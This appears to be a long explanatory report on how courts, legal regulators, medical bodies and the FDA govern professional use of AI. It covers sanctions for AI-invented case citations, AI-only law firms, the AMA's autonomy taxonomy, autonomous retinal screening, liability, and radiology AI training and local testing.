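The usual source for the number of cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by a researcher, Charlotin. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal software.

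The database includes people who represent themselves, so not all of these errors are lawyers'. It also omits any false citation that nobody noticed. It doesn't show how often lawyers who use AI file false citations, because nobody has counted the filings they prepare with it. Greater use of AI and more suspicion from judges could each have raised the total, even if each lawyer had become more careful.

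The sanctions range from a reprimand to the loss of the case. The High Court describes an English appeal in which a former solicitor challenging his removal from the profession cited 25 nonexistent cases. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal. Contempt of court can bring up to two years in prison. Deliberately giving an English court false material to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison, though the High Court expected police referrals to be extremely rare.

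As a sanction, a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, ordered a law firm's partners to audit every document that a new lawyer had filed since joining and to report how many contained hallucinations, according to EIN Presswire's *AI competence is no longer optional, judges tell Bar convention* (2026). The audit probably took the partners far more time than checking the citations before filing would have.

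Courts also use training as a sanction. DeRosa (2026) reports in *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs* that the Connecticut Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to complete continuing education after ChatGPT caused seven errors in the lawyer's filings. The court attributed the errors to negligence, not intent to deceive. In another American case, described in Esquire Deposition Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence*, a lawyer had to pay opposing counsel $4,000 and attend a course on AI-generated citations.

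### What was compulsory in 2026

Few of the binding rules require lawyers to take training, and those that do tend to concern technology in general. A March 2026 order, published in New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2026), requires the state's lawyers to earn one continuing education credit in "technology-related subjects" every two years. LawNext counts New Jersey as the fourth state to require continuing education in technology. The order does not single out AI, so a lawyer who uses AI every day could apparently earn the credit without studying it.

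Courts have been more willing to amend their rules on filings. New York's Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, and to ensure that their submissions are accurate and cite no fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). The rule does not require lawyers to prove that they understand the technology.

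Under a Florida rule in effect since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to EIN Presswire's *Supreme Court amends rules to address AI use in court filings* (2026). The rule does not address whether the signer understands the AI tool. A judge may impose sanctions after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard. The Florida Supreme Court adopted the rule mainly to replace differing local orders, some of which required people to disclose their use of AI. The rule applies to every citation, whether or not AI produced it, so a court need not establish how an error arose, which was one difficulty in *Ayinde*.

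Competence for judges in Arizona also requires knowledge of the benefits and risks of technology relevant to the job, under a comment in the state's judicial code that took effect on 1 January 2026. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *AI Drives Arizona's First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule* calls it the first such provision in the country. The comment creates a duty to be competent but does not require judges to attend a course. New York's court system does require training for its judges and staff, under its interim AI policy of October 2025.

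Solicitors in England and Wales have had no compulsory hours of continuing professional development since 2016, and the SRA does not propose to bring them back, according to Manchester Law Society's *SRA Continuing Competence Consultation* (2026). In a consultation that closed in July 2026, the SRA instead proposed mandatory ethics discussions, better records of learning, and a power to require targeted training where there are concerns about competence, according to Solicitor News' *SRA consults on tougher continuing competence rules for solicitors* (2026). The SRA has not yet adopted these proposals.

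The SRA's August 2026 warning notice creates no new duty, but solicitors who fail to have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action. Supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. A firm must have at least one person with three years' practice as a lawyer to supervise its regulated work, but that person can meet the requirement without having used an AI tool.

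Two other American texts do not bind lawyers in this way. One is a rule like the state's that a federal judge in Florida has proposed for the federal courts. The other is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October. Its 96 pages cover competence, verification, confidentiality, fees and other matters, but they are guidance from a voluntary association, whereas New York's courts can enforce Part 161.

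### Garfield.Law and the line with autonomy

In spring 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Its system helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm's system pursues unpaid invoices. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old, looks up the debtor's finances in the public register of companies, and advises the client whether she has a claim. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50. If the debtor replies, it prompts the client for any further facts and drafts a response. It can also issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor does not answer, reply to a defence, and prepare the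 documents and written argument for trial.

The system is not allowed to propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. This should prevent the error in *Mata*, though the system could still misunderstand a contract or miss a deadline.

The client must approve every step and reviews the facts in a letter before it goes out, so the SRA says that Garfield "is not autonomous". The letters and court documents are advisory output, but the client who adopts them may know nothing about law. She can see if a letter gives the wrong amount, but she probably can't tell whether the system has applied the wrong time limit.

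Some errors would never reach a lawyer for approval. If the system wrongly advises a client that she has no claim, she may give up, and there will be no letter for anyone to check. Letting such advice reach clients without a lawyer's involvement would be hard to reconcile with Opinion 512, which does not allow lawyers to leave legal advice to AI alone.

Named solicitors are accountable for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The RICS standard similarly requires a named person to be responsible, but through a written decision about each output, whereas here the solicitors are responsible for the firm's work as a whole. The firm must also carry the minimum insurance the SRA requires of all law firms.

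Philip Young, the solicitor who founded the firm, told the Law Society Gazette that he was checking all outputs himself, which would clearly become impossible if the business grew. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the system's accuracy. A lawyer would then see only some of the documents, and the client alone would approve the rest.

If the firm checks the claims most likely to go wrong, it should find more errors than dip sampling would for the same effort. But it would learn less about how often the system errs overall, and it could miss a fault in claims that look routine, so a sensible plan would also include some random checks.

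Garfield has since won its first trial, over £7,000 owed to a freelancer. The system prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it. Users have started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. These figures suggest that people find the service useful, but they do not measure its error rate. One win also proves little about accuracy, particularly because the other side's lawyers and a judge scrutinised the papers in that case, and many debtors will pay or give in long before their claims reach that stage.

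The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. No other country currently mirrors the SRA's approach, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). LawFairy follows fixed decision pathways and does not use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, although *Future of law* describes it as delivering its services entirely through AI. Because the pathways are fixed, LawFairy's lawyers can check the legal rules before launch, which is harder with a system that composes a new answer each time.

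### Whether the old duties are enough

Supporters of the existing duties can point out that these already cover the known failures. A lawyer who cites a fake case in court breaks her duty to the court whether she got it from ChatGPT, a trainee or her own client. Broad duties also do not go out of date when the tools change, and courts have strong powers to enforce them. The SRA received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. That is few for a profession with well over 100,000 practising solicitors, although reports are a poor measure of errors that nobody noticed.

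Sanctions come after the harm, when the opponent has already paid lawyers to search for imaginary cases and the court has lost time. Fear of punishment might still prevent further false citations, and in 2023 some observers expected the publicity around *Mata* to have that effect. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, and calls that hope naive. Publicity and sanctions haven't stopped false citations, though nobody can say how many they have prevented without a count of AI-assisted filings.

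Compulsory training would come before the harm, but *Ayinde* gives reasons to doubt that a short course on AI would have been enough. The pupil barrister said she already knew that AI was not a reliable source. The solicitor in the other case trusted his client's research, which would have been a serious mistake even if the client had used only books. Both failed to check the research, which lawyers learn to do early in their careers. Training may help people who do not know that AI invents cases, but the experiments on over-reliance are better evidence of whether training makes people check.

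False citations are also an unusually easy test of the existing duties. A lawyer who looks up every case in a reliable database should catch almost all the invented ones and will rarely reject a real one. If she misses a fake, her opponent or the judge may catch it. Nobody is as well placed to catch a bad contract clause or poor advice given in private, and such errors may come to light only years later, if at all. Court records therefore provide little evidence of how well lawyers supervise AI in work that never reaches a judge.

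A change in a firm's routine may do more to prevent false citations than a training course or a fine. The law centre in *Ayinde* had not routinely checked the cases that barristers cited. Its chief executive has since told his colleagues to check every one.

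## How American medicine separates assistive from autonomous AI

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can discipline those who misuse an AI tool, but they have no power over the tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, regulates medical devices, including some software, and can keep unsafe tools off the market. Software that diagnoses or prescribes without a doctor raises questions of both device safety and medical licensing. The FDA does not decide who may practise medicine, so its authorisation does not settle whether state law lets software do a licensed doctor's work.

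Two national bodies have tried to set expectations for doctors who use AI, though neither can license or discipline anyone. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is a non-profit that represents the state boards. The American Medical Association (AMA) is an association of doctors that lobbies governments and maintains the codes doctors use to bill insurers.

### What the boards' federation expects of a doctor

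In April 2024, delegates from the 70 state medical and osteopathic boards adopted the Federation of State Medical Boards' policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the policy, doctors are "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and should be accountable for any harm that occurs. Boards should scrutinise that use more closely as the tool's function comes closer to practising medicine, so a tool that recommends treatment should receive more scrutiny than one that schedules appointments.

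Suppose an AI tool recommends an antibiotic. If the doctor prescribes it, she should be able to explain why. Even if the patient recovers, following the AI without a reason may fall below the standard of care, which is the care a competent doctor would provide. If she prescribes something else, she should document why and be ready to defend her choice if the patient does badly. Her reason should generally be that following the AI would not have met the standard of care. She cannot ignore the recommendation once she has it, because the record must show how she used it.

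The policy expressly asks for a written reason only when the doctor departs from the advice, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. This should discourage doctors from overriding correct advice, but it may also discourage a busy doctor from correcting the AI when it is wrong. The requirement also fits awkwardly with ordinary practice, where two drugs may both meet the standard of care and the doctor chooses the one that better suits the patient.

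Some algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow. FSMB does not want boards to prohibit these "black box" tools, since they may still help patients. The doctor does not have to explain each step of the calculation, but she should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output and explain why following or rejecting it met the standard of care. It is fair to ask her to justify her decision, because she can defend a prescription from the patient's symptoms and history. Interpreting how the AI reached its output is harder, since a plausible explanation may be wrong.

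Under the policy, doctors should know the particular tool they use, as lawyers should under the ABA's opinion. This includes knowing its design, training data and outputs, so that they can judge its reliability and notice bias. Doctors should also tell patients when and how they use AI, and be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves. They must check any notes that AI writes for them. Boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019 on poor record-keeping, so doctors who don't check AI-written notes carefully could be disciplined.

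When FSMB (2024) released the policy, it announced that it "recommends requiring continuing medical education focused on AI". The policy itself is weaker. In it, FSMB writes that doctors "should regularly engage" in accredited courses on the uses, benefits and risks of AI, and that medical schools should teach the subject, but it does not ask boards to make the courses compulsory. The policy does not specify a number of hours or a test.

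None of this binds a doctor directly. In its collection of policies, FSMB describes them as "intended to give guidance and encourage consistency" among the boards, and each state decides what to adopt. But FSMB presents this policy as an application of duties that doctors already have, so a board could use its ordinary rules to discipline a doctor who prescribed whatever the software suggested.

### The billing codes: who draws the conclusion

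Appendix S of the AMA's billing codes classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, according to what the machine contributes, and divides the autonomous services into three levels. It does not define AI. In the AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*, a physician explains that the appendix exists because the codes describe a doctor's work, and there was no precedent for describing work that a machine does on the doctor's behalf.

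The AMA's panel revised the appendix in May 2026 to clarify the boundaries between the categories. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the revision kept the core structure. The table follows the earlier wording, including the levels in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*. The last column separately shows whether a person must adopt the output before it takes effect.

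| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does | Can the output take effect without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing a conclusion | Interprets the data | No |
| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data | Interprets the result | No |
| Autonomous, level I | Draws a conclusion and offers options for diagnosis or treatment | Acts to implement an option, or contests it | No |
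| Autonomous, level II | Draws a conclusion and initiates diagnosis or treatment, with an alert or a chance to override | Overrides if necessary, and may have to act to implement | Sometimes |
| Autonomous, level III | Draws a conclusion and initiates treatment | Must take the initiative to contest it | Yes |

The AMA calls a level I system autonomous because it reaches a clinical conclusion by itself, but the system is still advisory because nothing should happen until a doctor acts. The AMA also uses "autonomous" for programs that start treatment, so readers need to know a system's level to understand what the term means in its case.

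At level II the system alerts the doctor or gives her an opportunity to step in, while at level III she has to notice a problem without that prompt, so supervision depends more on her vigilance. But the appendix sets no training or qualification requirements for either level. It is a guide to describing services for billing, and a service's category does not determine whether a state allows it.

### The FDA test: whether the doctor can check

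Congress made a different distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The criteria for this exclusion are law, but the FDA interprets them in non-binding guidance, which it has revised twice this year. The 6 January version, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes as an incremental update, replaced guidance from 2022, and another version replaced it on 29 January.

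Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
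3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it in deciding about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion concerns supervision. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, National Law Review reports. Urgency matters because a doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to read an explanation.

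A small change can bring software back under regulation, as the FDA's examples show. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within 24 hours, it remains a focus of FDA oversight. A program may also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, if a professional reviews and finalises it. If the program analyses the scan itself, it is a regulated device.

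As that last example shows, the FDA's exemption does not separate advisory from autonomous AI. A tool that marks a suspected bleed on a head scan fails the first criterion, even if a doctor checks every scan before anyone acts on it. Many regulated devices are advisory. To be exempt, software must advise, show its reasons, and work from the kind of information doctors commonly discuss.

The fourth criterion also depends on the developer's intent, and a developer can satisfy it by supplying the right information. The software's legal status does not change if the doctor never reads that information, and the criterion does not require her to be competent to review it. A cancer specialist, for example, may be able to judge the basis for a chemotherapy recommendation that means little to a family doctor.

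### A system that reads the retina alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye screening. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first AI system allowed to screen for this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and if the pictures are good enough, the software reports whether it detected more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should be screened again in a year.

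Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system at 10 primary care sites. It identified 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people tested had the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 of the others unnecessarily. The staff who operated it in the trial needed no experience of eye imaging and took a four-hour course, which taught them to use the system and take usable photographs but not to check its conclusions.

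Under the AMA's classification the system is autonomous, and the billing codes have included an entry for autonomous retinal analysis since 2021. It appears to belong at level I, because it offers a conclusion and a doctor or clinic has to arrange the referral. But that level fits the positive results much better than the negative ones. A specialist examines patients who test positive and can correct a false alarm, while patients who test negative go home, so the AI's conclusion takes effect without anyone adopting it. The 13 patients it missed may have to wait a year for another chance at detection, unless they notice symptoms first.

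The system analyses medical images, so it fails the first criterion of the FDA test and is a device. It would also have trouble meeting the fourth, since it is meant for clinics where nobody can read a retinal photograph. The developer had to show the FDA evidence of accuracy before selling the system. When a clinician cannot check individual results, this kind of evidence has to provide much of the assurance that prior review provides elsewhere.

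The system is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's own policy on human oversight, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). Under the policy, clinical decisions influenced by AI should include points at which a "qualified human" can intervene, defined as a licensed physician with the qualifications and training to provide the same service without AI. This is the strictest standard of competence in these American texts. It also guards against deskilling, because a doctor who can no longer provide the service without AI no longer qualifies. Many family doctors would not meet it for retinal screening. The policy allows "few exceptions" without listing them, and this system presumably has to be one.

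The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it takes responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as labelled, and that it carries malpractice insurance. This fits the AMA's policy that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept it. The clinic presumably remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as testing a patient whom the label excludes or failing to arrange a referral. The company's promise does not stop an injured patient from suing the clinic, though it should help the clinic recover the cost.

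### The decisions of May and June 2026

Both FSMB and the AMA returned to autonomous AI in 2026, after Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. On 19 May, FSMB announced a workgroup that will pay particular attention to AI tools performing clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026), the group will write a report with recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. The report will cover practitioners' qualifications and oversight duties, patient consent, documentation and the standards of care that should apply to AI tools. The announcement includes no date for the report.

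Standards of care for the tools themselves would be new for the boards, although the 2024 policy had already advised them to look at how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they would keep oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, considered three resolutions in June:

- Resolution 238 asked the AMA to lobby for a ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a doctor in managing care.
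- Resolution 246 asked it to write model laws, including one that would prohibit FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".
- Resolution 249 asked it to seek regulation and licensing of autonomous clinical AI by "an appropriate body", with direct physician supervision.

The resolution against licensing began with Roxanne Tyroch, a doctor in the AMA's private practice section. She cited the Utah pilot, a bill in Congress to let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and a model law from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, for an autonomous AI provider. FSMB was an odd target because it grants no licences, but its model guidelines could influence the states.

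The third resolution came from the AMA's section for doctors in training. Its first draft opposed only AI prescription services without direct physician oversight. According to AMA's *Report of Reference Committee* (2026), a committee of the section broadened it to all autonomous clinical AI, because it expected the technology to expand beyond prescribing, and added the call for licensing. Another AMA section wanted to prevent AI from getting a licence at all, although both sections wanted doctors in charge.

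AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record, shows that the delegates passed a substitute for all three resolutions instead of adopting the ban on licensing. Under the substitute, the AMA will study the regulation and licensure of autonomous and semiautonomous AI that performs clinical functions, including its possible effects on the profession and on relationships with patients.

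The delegates also dropped the ban on independent AI diagnosis and prescribing. The committee had recommended keeping it, and the adopted resolution still has the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". But its text directs the AMA to seek laws that set conditions on autonomous and semiautonomous tools. They must:

- integrate with the physician-led team and operate at the direction of the treating physician;
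- respect continuity of care;
- have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective;
- be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability and documentation; and
- follow the AMA's existing AI policy.

The AMA's later account, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), gives the same list. The AMA's press release was firmer, describing AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". But the resolution covers autonomous tools and calls for doctors to direct them.

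The conditions are probably more workable than the ban. A law against AI as an independent diagnostic tool might well have covered the retinal screening system, which has FDA authorisation and an AMA billing code. Under the adopted text, a family doctor who orders the screening could say that she directs its use. But "at the direction of" could mean either that a doctor approves each prescription or that she switches on a system and lets it handle hundreds of patients. The existing policy on qualified humans, which has few exceptions, points towards the first reading.

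Delegates argued partly about safety and partly about the profession. A MedPage Today report, reposted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), describes a case that Avani Patel, a doctor from Mississippi, had heard from another delegate. An AI program reported a patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes, but the figure was the patient's haemoglobin level. A doctor who opened the laboratory report would probably have caught the mistake at once, so the case is a good argument for reviewing that kind of output before it is used. However, it is a second-hand anecdote and does not show how often such errors occur.

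Leanna Knight, a doctor in training from Rhode Island, feared that health systems would deploy AI disproportionately in poorer communities, so that vulnerable patients would get "algorithmic care" while others saw a doctor. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted more study before any resolution. The academy supports AI where doctors can verify the output, and she objected to treating renewals of drugs such as anticoagulants as merely administrative.

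Supporters of licensing start with the shortage of doctors. A 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in Hodges's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), argues that the supply of doctors is tightening while demand grows, and that AI systems now show abilities that overlap with clinical work. It concludes that the shortage creates an urgent need for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. The shortage is also the best answer to Knight's worry, because some patients in poorer communities would otherwise wait months for a doctor or never see one. But this answer works only if the AI is good enough, and the shortage does not show that it is.

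The June resolution matters only if legislators act on it. A 2025 Texas law already bars insurers from using AI to decide, "wholly or partly", that care is unnecessary or experimental, and requires an appropriately trained and qualified person to make that decision, Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The AMA's policy for insurers is more specific about the reviewer, who should be a doctor with a full licence in the state and from the specialty that typically manages the patient's condition. Neither description of the reviewer mentions training in AI.

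The AMA also does not call for compulsory training for doctors who treat patients. *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* (2025) commits the AMA to improving access to AI courses for students and practising doctors. In June 2026 its delegates added that training is "highly recommended" before doctors use AI in the medical record. Radiologists can take more specialised courses.

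### Whether one doctor should answer for the AI

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known objection to holding the doctor responsible for everything. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system and its makers, because the blame for a failure falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over it.

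One objection to FSMB's policy is that it holds a doctor accountable for any harm even though she may not have chosen the tool, cannot inspect its code and cannot tell from her own patients whether its scores are well calibrated. When a hospital or insurer selects an AI tool, the policy says it should educate doctors, give them access to performance reports and review the tool regularly. But a medical board can enforce only what the policy expects of doctors.

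The counterargument is that patients need one identifiable person who is accountable for their care. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor share responsibility, each can blame the others, and an injured patient may have to sue all three. A doctor who could lose her licence also has a strong reason to check the AI's output and refuse a tool she doesn't trust. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on AI, told Pierce that a physician must be "actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making", and warned that the patient-physician relationship would otherwise break down.

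This reply is convincing when the doctor can detect the error and has the time and authority to correct it. It is reasonable, for example, to hold a doctor responsible for checking the laboratory report of the patient whose haemoglobin the AI misread. The reply is much weaker when she could not have found the error. Blaming her then does not protect the patient any further, and it may reduce the developer's incentive to fix the fault.

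Under AMA policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks of an AI tool and prevent the harm. A hospital or insurer should be liable if it requires doctors to use a tool and thereby prevents them from reducing its risks. Doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. The principle is sound, though the AMA represents doctors and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The policy also gives doctors some incentive not to ask questions, so much depends on how courts interpret "reason to know". If the phrase covers what a doctor would have learned from the performance reports that FSMB wants hospitals to provide, ignoring those reports would not protect her from liability.

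A patient can have one doctor to turn to without that doctor being liable for every error. With retinal screening, the family doctor can explain the result, arrange the referral and deal with complaints, while the developer pays damages for a misdiagnosis. Discipline is harder to divide, because a medical board can suspend a doctor who repeatedly misses eye disease, but software has no licence to suspend. Removing the software from use would depend on the FDA, the developer or the clinics that bought it.

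## Training and certification in radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, were early users of AI advice, and their societies now offer more specific AI training than medicine as a whole does. Under voluntary programs, a radiologist can earn a certificate by taking a course in imaging AI, and a hospital or practice can earn recognition for how it manages its AI tools.

### A syllabus for four roles

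Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, list what people who work with imaging AI should know. Four North American societies, whose members include radiologists, medical physicists and imaging informatics specialists, developed the syllabus together. It divides the material by role:

| Role | Main competencies |
|---|---|
| User | How algorithms behave, effective use, limitations, safe use, giving feedback |
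| Purchaser | Evaluating the vendor, checking that the tool suits the site, testing its performance before deployment, monitoring it afterwards, judging its value |
| Clinical collaborator (a doctor who helps to develop a tool) | Defining the use case, preparing data, evaluating the model, trying out early versions |
| Developer | Identifying clinical problems, understanding medical data, evaluating the model, deploying it, knowing the regulations |

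Kitamura and colleagues deliberately left the teaching method to whoever runs a course, so one radiologist could cover the list by watching videos and another by practising on real scans.

Users should understand that AI fails in ways a human colleague would not. A tool tends to work best on images like those in its training data. It may suddenly get worse if a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its imaging settings or starts to see different kinds of patients. Users should know whom to contact when that happens. They should also know what the FDA cleared the tool to do.

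Radiologists also need to interpret some explanations of AI output with care. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output. Kitamura and colleagues class such maps as pseudo-explanations, which may be less reliable than explanations from models designed to be explainable.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of recommendations from the main association of American radiologists, also says that users should understand how the frequency of a disease affects a tool's performance. Suppose a tool flags 90% of head bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. In an emergency department where 200 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, it flags 180 real bleeds and 80 other scans, so 69% of its flags are right. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, it flags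 18 real bleeds and 98 other scans, so about 16% are right. A radiologist who moved from the emergency department to the clinic and trusted the flags as much as before would accept many false alarms.

This knowledge helps a radiologist decide when to doubt a tool, but she also has to recognise the abnormality herself. Like the AMA, the college defines a qualified user as a licensed doctor able to provide the same service without AI. It also expects the user to be trained in the particular tool and able to judge whether its output is valid, but it does not propose a test of that ability.

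Radiologists also need practice at choosing between their own reading and the tool's when the two differ. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a narrative review, lists appropriate reliance on AI among the core competencies on which the literature converges. The joint syllabus warns users about automation bias, but radiologists who know about the bias can still give in to it at the end of a long shift.

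### What one certificate involves

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one of the four societies behind the syllabus, sells certificate courses to individuals. Its current introductory course, the *Foundational AI Certificate Program (2026)*, started on 15 July 2026. The course has six on-demand modules, which RSNA has estimated should take no more than three hours each on average, or about 18 hours in total. It costs most members $575, trainees $425 and non-members $725. RSNA sets no entry conditions, and physicists, data scientists and researchers can also take the course, so the certificate does not show that its holder can read a scan.

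RSNA's *Foundational Certificate Curriculum* starts with the history of AI in radiology and the ethics of using patients' data. The third module covers how to select and prepare data, and the fourth covers labelling the data, choosing and validating a model, and measuring its performance. Much of this suits a collaborator or developer better than a user. Someone who reads scans with a commercial tool will rarely need to split a dataset for training and testing, but understanding performance measures should help them judge a vendor's claims.

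Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert (2021), in *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, reviewed training programmes across the field and found that most taught the basics of AI passively. They argued that radiologists who will work with AI rather than develop it need practical exercises with real applications.

RSNA advertises the new version of its course as a way to learn when to trust AI, partly by working through realistic clinical scenarios. This is closer to what users need, but RSNA does not describe any test in which participants read scans alongside AI outputs, some of them wrong, and are scored on the errors they catch and the correct outputs they leave alone. One doctor quoted in RSNA's publicity says its courses helped him "spot algorithm errors". They may have, but only such a test could confirm it.

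Finkelstein, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Certificate Program on Radiology Resident Education*, followed 42 residents (trainee specialists) who took the earlier version of the course over four months, with a quiz on the lectures after each module. Their average score on an assessment of AI knowledge and skills rose from 37% before the course to 73% afterwards. The scores are clear evidence of learning, but they do not show whether the residents would catch more of a tool's errors or make fewer false overrides.

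While RSNA was promoting the certificate, Imaging Technology News (2021) reported that it would help radiologists "continually refresh their AI skills", but RSNA does not appear to require holders to renew it. According to RSNA (2025), the first version opened in January 2022 and was due to go offline in July 2026. Radiologists who completed it in 2022 can presumably still list it on their CVs.

The RSNA certificate appears to have no legal effect. RSNA does not license doctors, and radiologists do not need its certificate to use an AI tool. The 2026 course also carries no continuing education credit, so radiologists cannot use it to meet a requirement for accredited training.

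### Recognition for sites

In June 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024) launched ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises organisations instead of individuals. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI Site Attestation Information*, a site must:

- set up a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead;
- keep an inventory of the AI models in use;
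- have its cybersecurity or compliance team check each model before deployment;
- have local experts assess each model on local data;
- document how it trains users, and give them the instructions for use; and
- monitor its models and register with Assess-AI, a national database for comparing performance.

A site earns recognition by attesting that it has these processes, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. The criteria do not set a minimum number of test cases or a pass mark. The college recommends training for users beyond the instructions but does not require it.

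The college's council approved the practice parameter in 2026. Under the text put to the council, practices should agree on what counts as acceptable performance before they test a tool, and keep logs of users' training. They should retrain users whenever the version or intended use changes, and the retraining should cover common pitfalls and lessons from monitoring. A radiologist who asks for a particular tool should stay out of the decision to adopt it. Users should also know how to work without the tool during an outage, which is a good reason for practices to guard against deskilling.

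The parameter also recommends logging each time a user accepts, rejects or overrides an output. A practice needs these records to measure how often its radiologists catch errors and how often they override correct outputs. The college does not intend the parameter to set a legal standard of care, so a practice that keeps no such log is not necessarily negligent.

### What local testing can reveal

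An individual radiologist may see too few cases to notice that an AI tool works badly at her hospital. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bleeds in the vendor's trials but only 80% on the hospital's newest scanner. A radiologist who sees 20 bleeds a year from that scanner would expect the tool to miss two, but it would miss about four. Even if she kept count, she could not conclude much, because a tool that catches 90% of bleeds would still miss four or more out of 20 about 13% of the time.

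A tool that catches 90% of bleeds should miss about 20 in 200, but across all ten radiologists this one misses about 40. The chance of a 90% tool missing that many is less than one in 10,000. The combined figures therefore show a fault that none of the radiologists could have established alone.

A radiologist cannot count the bleeds that both she and the tool missed. In an acceptance test, experts can establish the right answer for each scan in advance, so the results include such misses. The hospital can also run the test before the tool affects any patient.

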